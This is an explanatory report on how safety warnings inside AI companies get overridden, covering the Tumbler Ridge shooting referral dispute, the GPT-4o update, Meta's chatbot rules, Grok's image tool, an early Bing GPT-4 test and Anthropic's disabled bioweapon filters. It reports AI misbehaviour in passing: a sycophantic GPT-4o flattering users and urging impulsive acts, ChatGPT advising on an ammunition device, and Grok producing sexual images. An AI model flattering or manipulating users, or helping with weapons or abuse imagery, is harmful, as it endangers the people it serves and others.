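# How Internal Safety Warnings at AI Companies Are Overridden, and What Oversight Law Requires

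## What counts as an internal warning, and who can overrule it

Staff at an AI company give an internal warning when they tell someone with the power to act that a product, release or user poses a risk of serious harm. Engineers who test new models give such warnings, as do reviewers who read conversations that the company's software has flagged as dangerous. Someone with authority overrides a warning by deciding not to take the recommended action.

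Overrides are a normal part of running a company, because safety staff would be in charge if all their recommendations took effect automatically. Some overrides matter because people got hurt afterwards, or could have, and because who knew about the risk is sometimes legally relevant.

Some warnings concern misuse risk, the risk that a person uses an AI system to cause harm, such as when a user seems to be planning a shooting. Others concern a model or feature and its deployment, which means making it available to users inside or outside the company. The two kinds of warning go through different channels.

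### The path of a warning

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, has published descriptions of both routes. For users, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process that starts with software. Blocklists, classifiers that sort text into categories, and AI models that reason about what a user wrote all flag conversations. A flag from this software is not yet a warning, because no member of staff has said anything. Trained reviewers then read the flagged conversation in context, including the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation for which the user loses the account, or escalate the case to people with more authority. A small share of cases gets a deeper investigation under structured criteria. Where conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI makes a referral, meaning that it reports the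 user to the police. OpenAI did not say in the post who decides whether to make a referral, or what a reviewer who disagrees with the decision can do.

Large developers publish safety frameworks that say how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out a formal process for deciding whether to deploy a model. Testers evaluate the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The panel judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, in biology or hacking for example, and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or propose further safeguards. Its role appears to be only advisory, because the chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can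 also decide without the panel, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the panel's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

The board sits above the chief executive. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and the company's *Update on safety and security practices* names Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. The committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. But company leadership briefs the committee on major releases, so a director may first hear of a warning from the executive who overrode it.

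Lawyers and compliance staff are also involved, from outside the ordinary chain. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy Californian and European law. Under it, a possible safety incident can come to light through monitoring software, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Response teams rate its severity and investigate, and the company determines whether any law requires it to notify the authorities. Staff who distrust the ordinary chain can use OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which asks them to report anything that could create a serious health or safety risk to customers or society and allows anonymous reports.

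Committee names and procedures differ between firms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, provides for outsiders to review the company's risk reports. The details also go out of date quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), goes back to 2023.

### Five forms of override

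Someone can override a warning months before it is raised, by writing a rule or setting a launch date, in which case nobody has to reject the warning when it comes.

The simplest way to overrule a warning is to reject it outright. For example, a safety team might ask for a month's delay to a voice feature, and the chief executive might read the request and launch on schedule anyway. OpenAI's framework allows its chief executive to do this. Such an override should leave a reasonably good record, because OpenAI commits to documenting the advisory panel's decision and reasoning and, in the Frontier Governance Framework, its own reasons for finding the remaining risk acceptable. Anyone who later obtains both documents can compare them.

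A threshold rule can screen out a warning without anyone rejecting it. Suppose a reviewer wants to call the police about a user who writes about shooting his co-workers, but company policy forbids it because he hasn't named a date. Whoever wrote the policy has overridden her, perhaps a year before she opened the case. OpenAI's current criteria take into account that users may never state a target, means and timing, but any threshold will still exclude some cases. OpenAI told a Canadian minister that it had banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025 but had not found grounds for a referral. Thresholds in the safety frameworks are far higher. The Frontier Governance Framework addresses severe harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and an attack by one man with a rifle would normally fall below that. Some threshold is unavoidable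 because no executive can read every case.

Some warnings never reach the person who could act on them. For example, an analyst may ask her manager to take a case to the lawyers, but he thinks it is weak and doesn't pass it on. He has no authority to decide the case, yet he has kept it from the people who do. The executives can then truthfully say that nobody told them. Anonymous reporting channels exist largely for this situation.

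The schedule can also leave no time to weigh a warning. For example, testers might receive a model on Thursday for release on Monday, find something alarming on Sunday, and need two weeks to confirm it. In that case, whoever set the release date made the decision to release, possibly before the model existed. Set checkpoints help somewhat, but they are of little use if the launch date cannot move. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

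Finally, the company can change the rule so that it no longer applies. Real changes are usually less clear-cut than dropping a test that a model has just failed. Anthropic's earlier policy required it to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced that trigger with more flexible responses, arguing in part that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead". OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI discloses the change publicly, and that it stays more protective than the rival.

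Changing a rule overrides a warning only if someone had raised one under the old rule or was about to, and outsiders can rarely tell. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra approached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI had already said in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, though a suspicious reader could still think the company was relaxing a rule just before it applied. Publishing changes helps address such doubts, and OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with its justifications within 30 days of any material change to its Frontier Governance Framework.

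### Overridden warnings and correct warnings

An overridden warning was not necessarily right. In an invented example, reviewers recommend 1,000 referrals to the police in a year, and the company makes 100 and declines 900. Of the 900 users it doesn't report, 3 go on to attack someone. Those three cases will get heavy press coverage, and each will look like a clear warning that the company ignored. But the company was wrong about only 1 in 300 of the users it declined to report, and reporting them all would have sent the police after 897 people who were never going to hurt anyone. If 4 of the 100 users it did report would otherwise have attacked, its screening was rather good, because those users were twelve times as likely to attack as the ones it didn't report, though three attacks may still be too many.

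Nobody outside the companies has these numbers for a real year. OpenAI disclosed that it made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company did not disclose how many users or conversations the referrals came from, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with any earlier quarter. Outsiders cannot calculate an error rate without a count of the cases that staff proposed for referral and the company declined.

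Even the company cannot know how many of the people it reported would have gone on to attack, because a successful referral prevents the attack that would have confirmed the threat. One referral that Rijo describes led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer, whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody, and his lawyer denies his guilt. The referral may have saved the child, but the fact that no killing took place doesn't show whether it did.

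Hindsight bias adds to the difficulty, because people who know how something turned out tend to believe it was more foreseeable than it was. A reader who knows that a user later shot someone will see signs of the shooting throughout his chats. The reviewer saw the same chats without knowing the outcome, in a queue with others that looked much like them. Judging her decision, or her superior's, requires asking what they knew at the time and how they handled similar cases. This standard can also count against the company. A warning of a one-in-ten danger may have been justified even if nothing happened, in which case the executive who dismissed it was just lucky.

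The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Overrides followed by a death are easier to find because a death brings a police investigation, reporters, and a lawsuit in which lawyers can demand internal email. An override that hurt nobody usually brings none of these. Warnings that managers followed are nearly as hard to find, and some surface because the company chose to announce them. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* covers one such case, OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company said "didn't quite meet the bar". Safety concerns did stop that release, but the case doesn't show how many others went ahead over somebody's objection.

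### Boards, officers and three kinds of legal duty

A company's board of directors, usually elected by shareholders, supervises the company and hires and fires its chief executive. Officers are the senior executives who run the business day to day, such as the chief executive and the general counsel (the company's top lawyer). Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders, which means they must use their power carefully and loyally, for the company's benefit rather than their own. They do not owe these duties to a stranger whom a user attacks.

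At OpenAI, "the board" could mean more than one body. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. According to the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law, while the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee the same kinds of risk for European purposes.

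An overridden warning can matter under three kinds of law, which differ in who can enforce them. Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties to the company. Shareholders can enforce these through a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers, in which any money recovered normally goes to the company. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, fiduciary duties include a duty of oversight, which requires trying in good faith to set up a reporting system and to respond to what it shows. Duties to injured people come mostly from tort law, which lets a victim claim compensation, for example by proving that the company's carelessness caused the injury. Duties to the state come from statutes and regulations that require a company to do things such as publish a framework or report an incident. A public authority enforces these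 duties, often by seeking a fine, and may not need to show that anyone was hurt.

Suppose a company releases an image tool over a tester's written objection, and a stalker uses it against a woman he has been following. She sues the company, and the tester's memo helps her prove that it could have foreseen the harm. Shareholders sue the directors, and the memo matters to their case only if it, or news of it, reached the board. The state asks whether the company had to report the event and whether it did so on time. The woman could win while the shareholders lose, because carelessness is enough for her claim, but directors are liable under the duty of oversight only if they acted in bad faith, meaning that they knowingly disregarded their duty. Breaking the company's own policy is not in itself illegal, though a statute may require a developer to follow the policies it has published.

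### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about overrides comes from several quarters, and hindsight and selection affect some of it more than the rest.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| One closely documented case | Who knew what and when, and which rule they applied | How often the same thing happens |
| Records of product launches (court exhibits, leaks, company accounts) | What staff wrote before a release and how executives answered | What the litigants, leakers or company left out |
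| Whistleblower accounts and staff surveys | How warnings fare, as the people who give them see it | Management's reasons, or the views of those who kept quiet |
| Accident inquiries in other industries | The whole chain from warning to disaster | Overrides that did no harm, or whether AI companies behave alike |
| Experiments and hotline data | Causes under controlled conditions, and patterns across many reports | How executives act with a major launch at stake |
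| Court doctrine | What directors and officers risk by ignoring a warning | What they do in cases that never reach a court |
| Statutes | What a company must do, and the penalty if it does not | Whether companies comply |
| Studies of legal duties | Whether conduct changed when the law did | Whether AI companies would respond in the same way |

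## The ChatGPT account flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, killed five students and an educational assistant, and shot herself. The attack injured at least 25 other people.

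Eight months before the shooting, OpenAI banned the shooter's ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. Some of its staff reportedly wanted to tell the police. OpenAI admits that it banned the account and did not tell the police, but who decided not to tell them, and why, is still in dispute.

### From the flag to the shooting

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) made the episode public. Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, and an automated review system flagged what she wrote. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, about a dozen staff then debated what to do. Some took the chats as a sign of possible real violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

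OpenAI confirmed part of this in a February 26, 2026, letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. OpenAI wrote that its software had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it for usage policy violations and a possible referral. The company banned the account and made no referral. The letter does not mention any disagreement among staff.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, but OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return failed to catch her. OpenAI says it discovered the second account only after her name became public, and that it then passed the account to the police.

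Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. According to the Journal, local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. They would therefore have had reason to take a report from OpenAI seriously, and might have checked again for guns. But their earlier interventions did not prevent the attack.

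### The "imminent and credible" threshold

OpenAI said it did not call the police because the account did not meet its threshold for doing so. According to AJC's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026), a case meets that threshold if it involves an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

On an ordinary reading, a threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if the attack seems likely to come soon. A case has to pass both tests, which rules out a user who sincerely plans to kill someone next year (not imminent) and a novelist writing about a shooting set tonight (not credible).

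OpenAI's current criteria allow for users who never state a target, means and timing, so its older criteria probably gave those details a lot of weight. If so, a teenager could describe shootings for days, alarm the people who read her chats, and still fall below the threshold because she never named a school or a date.

The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who thought in June that no attack was imminent may well have been right. If so, the fault lay more in the rule than in how anyone applied it. Requiring imminence excludes people who are still months away from acting, when the police would have the most time to intervene. But it also helps protect users' privacy and avoid the distress that needless police involvement can cause, both of which OpenAI told the Journal it weighs against the risk of violence.

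OpenAI has also worded its finding in two ways. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* quotes the company as having found no "credible or imminent planning", which seems to rule out planning of either kind. In the letter to Solomon, OpenAI wrote that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold, which leaves room for a credible threat that was not imminent. The difference may just be loose drafting, but it matters because the plaintiffs say that OpenAI's own reviewers found the threat credible. If they are right, OpenAI could still have complied with a rule that required the threat to be both credible and imminent.

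### Three accounts of the decision

The Journal attributed the decision to "OpenAI leaders" without naming any, and some later retellings left the leaders out. In Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026), the dozen staffers debated whether to alert the authorities and "ultimately decided not to", so that account contains no override. In the Journal's original report, some staff asked for a referral and leaders turned them down.

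The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, alleging that the company had stayed silent to protect its reputation and its upcoming stock market listing (The Verge, *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI*, 2026). Thirty more plaintiffs sued in September. They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team reviewed the chats, concluded that they "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people", and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force. They also allege that the global affairs team then overruled the investigators (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, heads the global affairs team, which handles public relations, public policy and political relationships.

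One of the September plaintiffs, a seventh-grade teacher named Deidre Rushlow, alleges that the decision was made by Lehane "or by someone in his chain of command", and that Altman ratified it. She alleges this "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that she believes it but has no firsthand knowledge of it. The "or" suggests her lawyers do not know which person decided. Lehane is not a defendant.

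Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators reported to him. Kwon said the investigations team and the legal department both report to him, and that they work out the standards for referrals and apply them to difficult cases. He also denied that political or public relations factors played any part.

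Kwon's denial is firm about Lehane, but in the statements that Bond quotes, he does not say who made the decision or whether the investigators agreed with it. If he is right about the reporting lines, a lawyer or manager in his own part of the company plausibly made the final decision. That would still be an override if the reviewers had recommended a referral, though a less scandalous one than the plaintiffs describe. Kwon is also an interested party, because he oversees the teams whose work is in question.

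| | Unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal | Plaintiffs | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did staff want a referral? | Some of about a dozen did | Yes, the investigators recommended one | No answer in the letter to Solomon or in Kwon's quoted statements |
| Who decided? | "OpenAI leaders" | The global affairs team, with Altman's approval | Not Lehane; investigators and lawyers report to Kwon |
| Why no referral? | No reason given | Fear of political and public relations fallout | The account did not meet the threshold |
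| Standing of the account | Anonymous reporting | Allegation, not yet tested in court | Admits the ban and the missing referral, denies Lehane's role |

The claim that staff disagreed is better supported than the claim about who overruled them. The Journal reported the disagreement, citing people familiar with the matter, months before the September plaintiffs sued, although those plaintiffs may be relying partly on the same people. The claims about Lehane and Altman come only from the complaints. No internal document showing who made the decision appears to be public.

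### The new criteria and the dispute over referrals

OpenAI told Solomon that it had changed its referral criteria "several months ago" with help from mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts. Such experts now also help it assess difficult cases. OpenAI wrote that under the new protocol it would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. The company made this judgment knowing what Van Rootselaar had gone on to do, so it may overstate how likely the new protocol is to lead to a referral.

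Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, after OpenAI had left similar questions unanswered the day before. The date matters because "several months" before late February 2026 would fall before the shooting. If the changes were in force by then, OpenAI already had a stricter policy and a record of a banned account that it later judged to meet the new criteria. A review of recent bans might have found that account. The letter contains no promise of such a review. According to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, Solomon asked for one in early March. He wanted the company to reassess, for possible referral to the RCMP, every message it had flagged in the past year.

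OpenAI promised Canadian police a direct point of contact, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds its software uses to flag violence. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the commitments "cold comfort" and said that companies could not be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds. In an open letter to the town in April, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police to the banned account. DW reported that Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

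The disagreement inside OpenAI seems to have gone beyond one account. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* summarizes a Journal report of a meeting where staff pushed the company to alert the authorities more often. According to the Journal, OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, and its legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. Both the meeting and the figure come from the Journal, so outlets that repeat them don't independently confirm them.

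If the figure is right, OpenAI made at most one referral a year for every several million users, based on its statement to Solomon that ChatGPT had to be safe for "hundreds of millions of users". At the earlier yearly rate, it would have taken 7 to 13 years to make the 200-odd referrals it disclosed for the third quarter of 2026. The two numbers may not be quite comparable, and growth in ChatGPT's use could explain some of the rise. But a rise that large suggests that the old threshold excluded many cases that OpenAI now thinks the police should see.

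The reported meeting fits Kwon's description of the company somewhat better than the plaintiffs', since the resistance came from lawyers worried about privacy and not from public relations staff. But it is weak evidence about June 2025, because an argument about how many cases to refer does not show who closed a particular case.

### The lawsuits

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375* records that the parents of a girl critically wounded in the attack filed the first civil suit. The seven April suits, filed later in federal court in San Francisco, accused OpenAI and Altman of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting.

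Eby blamed OpenAI for the next wave of lawsuits, saying that the company had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The thirty plaintiffs who sued in September include school staff and people who were students there at the time, according to Chiang's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). The province then filed its own suit. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). By November there were 41 suits, including one from the local school district.

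OpenAI first tried to move the cases to Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes dozens of motions in September, in which the company argued that the shooting raised questions about British Columbia's policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records were there. The plaintiffs answered on November 5 that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California. Both sides could be right about where the witnesses are, since the people who saw the shooting are mostly in Canada and the people who know about the referral decision seem to be mostly in California.

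On November 18, OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to throw out all 41 suits. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports their two main arguments. First, they argue that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, as it covers books and video games. This argument applies most directly to claims about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar. Second, they argue that neither of them had a duty to warn the police of impending violence.

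Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had argued in October that OpenAI did have a duty to warn. He relied on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and said that ChatGPT had played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither the defendants nor ChatGPT are licensed psychotherapists. Whether the law required a referral is a separate question from who blocked one, but the answer could decide whether the public ever learns who did. If OpenAI had no duty to warn, it doesn't matter to that claim whether Lehane, a lawyer or a junior reviewer made the decision, and the judge could dismiss the claim without hearing from any of them.

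OpenAI has so far failed to keep the chat logs from the public. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that they be released on December 8 with narrow redactions. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found that OpenAI and Altman had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy that outweighed the public's interest in access. She called a blanket sealing request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published much of the material.

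OpenAI had argued for sealing by citing British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing RCMP investigation, and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for sealing and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the American law applies to ChatGPT. Chats about weapons and explosives stay sealed for now, and the two sides have 14 days to meet about a narrower proposal for sealing them. Corley refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to a user who described herself as a minor with mental health problems.

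### Which records would settle it

The logs could show what the reviewers saw, including whether Van Rootselaar ever mentioned a target or a date. Anyone using them to judge the June 2025 decision will need to check when she wrote each message and from which account. Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had made "super cute" and advised her on improving it. If that exchange took place on the second account, it would be evidence of a failure by the chatbot and the system for catching banned users, but not by the reviewers, who never saw it. The sealed chats about weapons may also matter most in determining whether she had discussed the means of an attack.

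The most useful record of who made the decision, which even complete logs would not show, would be the case file from June 2025, with the reviewers' notes, any written recommendation, and the name of whoever closed the case. Messages between the staff who debated the account and the leaders who decided would show the reasons people gave before any lawsuit. Any discussion of public relations would probably be in those messages. The referral criteria then in force, with a record of who had approved them, would show whether the leaders applied a rule or made an exception. An organization chart from that month could settle the dispute over whom the investigators reported to, although people outside a reporting line can still influence a decision. Lehane, Kwon, Altman and the reviewers could also testify under oath.

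Several parties might obtain some of this information. The plaintiffs can demand internal documents if their suits proceed. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that the company is contesting the order. The province's chief coroner has called an inquest. Solomon has said Canada's AI safety institute has access to all of OpenAI's protocols. That access should help clarify the criteria but may not cover individual case files.

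A complete file on Van Rootselaar would not settle whether OpenAI's threshold for reporting users was unreasonable in 2025, because that also depends on the other users OpenAI declined to report. Most of those users presumably never attacked anyone, so no court is likely to ask for their files.

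## Warnings before product launches, from court exhibits, leaks and company accounts

Outsiders have learned about product launches in more ways than they have about decisions on individual users' accounts, because launches involve more staff and bad ones are hard to hide. Companies have published explanations, employees have talked to reporters, and lawyers have filed internal messages in court. Of four product decisions between 2022 and 2026 that at first look like overrides, there is evidence for only two, OpenAI's GPT-4o update and xAI's Grok image tool, that staff gave a warning before the company went ahead.

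### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The updated model was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The fullest account of the decision to release the update is OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later.

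OpenAI ran several checks before releasing a new version of a model. Automated tests scored the model on things like math, coding and personality. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm a malicious user might do. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and the company looked at their ratings and how they used it. Experienced staff also did what they called "vibe checks", spending a lot of time talking to the model.

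The warning came from expert testers during the vibe checks. Some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI had no launch test for it.

OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to hold back the update because of testers' subjective impressions, even though the automated tests and the A/B test looked good. It says it launched the update because the users who tried the model liked it. It does not say who made the decision or whether any tester had asked for a delay.

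The user ratings were weaker evidence than they looked. People often like flattery, so a flattering model should do well in a test of whether people like it. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, so the A/B test partly measured what the model had already been trained to produce. But the testers' warning was weak too. No tester is known to have said that anyone could get hurt, so it barely counts as an internal warning. Most executives who heard "slightly off" from a few testers and saw good results everywhere else would probably have launched.

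By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The update was therefore in general use for about four days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter explanation from OpenAI, says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

In the post-mortem, OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems with a model's personality and behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the metrics look good. That would give testers much more power than they had in April 2025, if someone enforces it when a launch date is close.

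The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let its automated tests and A/B tests "overrule those vibe checks". This fairly describes which evidence prevailed, but it leaves out that someone at OpenAI decided to trust the numbers over the testers.

### Meta's chatbot rules for children

In August 2025, Reuters reported on a 200-page set of internal guidelines for Meta's chatbots, which an anonymous employee had leaked. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, which summarizes this and other leaks, the guidelines allowed chatbots to engage children "romantically or sensually" and to give false medical information if they added a disclaimer. AIWI has an interest in showing that leaks work, because it offers confidential help to people inside AI companies who are considering speaking up.

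AIWI does not mention any warning. Meta's legal staff, engineering staff and chief ethicist had approved the guidelines. These are some of the people one would expect to object, so the leak is better evidence that Meta's internal checks failed to produce a warning than that someone overrode one. The employee who leaked the document presumably disapproved of it, but may never have told anyone at Meta.

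Managers could still have used the guidelines to dismiss later warnings, such as a reviewer's complaint about a chatbot flirting with a 13-year-old. It is not known whether this ever happened, or why Meta allowed such conversations.

Meta confirmed that the document was real and quickly revised it, which suggests that the company did not want to publicly defend a rule that several of its departments had approved. Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, the Senate opened an investigation, and Meta later overhauled its policies on teenagers and chatbots.

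### xAI's Grok image tool

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which is also available on his social network X. Around the start of 2026, people were using Grok to make sexual images of real people, for example by asking it to undress someone in a photograph. In February, The Washington Post published an account based on information and internal documents from more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI.

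According to AIWI's summary, safety teams "repeatedly warned management" that the companies' AI tools could let people make sexual images of children. This is the clearest warning in the four cases because staff named a specific, serious harm more than once.

The former employees blamed Musk. They said he had made a strategic decision to let Grok produce pornography and had pushed a metric called "user active seconds", presumably a measure of how long people spend using the product. Engagement may well have been his motive, but that is an inference by people who disagreed with him. The summary does not make clear which managers received the safety teams' warnings. Musk may have rejected them himself, or he may have pushed for more engagement without seeing them because someone below him failed to pass them on.

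xAI's safety organization had only two or three people for most of 2025. So few people could not have examined much, and some risks probably produced no warning because nobody had time to look. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recalls Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety. If that is accurate, it is hard to see who at xAI would have had the job of objecting to a launch.

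AIWI reports that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress people, but does not explain how this was measured. French police raided xAI's offices days after the Post's article. Their investigation probably began before the article, because police rarely prepare a raid that quickly and AIWI itself writes that criminal investigations "expanded" at that point. AIWI still lists the raid among the consequences of anonymous disclosures.

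Management had other reasons to know about the danger. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI workers told Business Insider about requests for sexual material involving children, and said that Grok had sometimes produced it. In 2024, xAI made no reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of such material, while other companies made 67,000 reports related to AI. The 2024 figure does not show what xAI did about anything its workers saw in 2025.

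AIWI records no reply from xAI to the former employees. But after Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI's lawyers told members of Congress that outdated instructions had led the chatbot to put engagement ahead of safety. Although that was a different failure, the admission makes the former employees' account of the company's priorities somewhat more believable.

### The GPT-4 test in India

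In 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft tested it in India in a new version of its search engine, Bing. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve such uses but had not yet approved this one. Senator Warren's office (2024) described the episode in a letter to Sam Altman, relying on reporting by The New York Times.

Nobody is known to have warned against the test beforehand. The board may have had concerns about the model, or it may have been about to approve it without any. A former OpenAI employee complained afterwards. The letter does not name whoever authorized the test or give a reason for not waiting. Microsoft at first denied the test had taken place, but admitted it after the former employee's report and questions from the press.

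Launching a product before a safety board finishes its review can be worse than overruling the board. An executive who overrules the board must at least hear its objection, and there is usually a document that someone can find later. With an early launch, there may be no objection on file.

There may have been a second bypass. AIWI summarizes an account by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on more than 250 interviews for her reporting on Altman. According to the summary, Altman said that OpenAI's legal department had approved GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, but the lawyer involved denied it. Altman may have invented the approval to get around a check, or he may have misunderstood the lawyer, but one disputed conversation is weak evidence for either explanation.

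Warren's office asked OpenAI to list every time a product had bypassed safety protocols and to explain when it allowed this. It also asked for a flowchart showing who could veto a release and when someone could overrule them. Full answers would be better evidence than any of these four cases, because they would include bypasses that caused no trouble.

### Anthropic's missing filters

Companies also have safety failures in which no one overrides a warning. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a long gap in the company's protections against biological weapons.

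In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the report's figures: about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admits that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker it worries about.

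The cause was a software flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught. Staff who looked at the logs would have seen no alarms, just as if the filters were working and nobody was misbehaving.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate tests of the model's defenses. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

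Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. That is plausible, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having spotted the dangerous conversations. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, argues that an eleven-month gap in a critical control is a serious incident whatever the outcome. Anthropic also corrected its February risk report, which had not considered the feedback platforms, and raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

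None of these accounts mentions an employee who noticed the gap and was overruled. If nobody noticed it, a better way to escalate warnings would not have helped. Anthropic needed someone to test whether the filters were running, for example by sending a forbidden question through the contractors' platform each week and checking that the software blocked it.

Someone must have built the flag, and someone must have applied it to outside contractors. If an engineer objected to either step and a manager told her to continue, the gap would have begun with an override. There is no evidence that this happened, but whether the gap began with an override or an unnoticed mistake depends on what people knew, and only Anthropic could find that out.

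### Comparing the cases

| Case | Evidence of a warning | Form of override | Main source and its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
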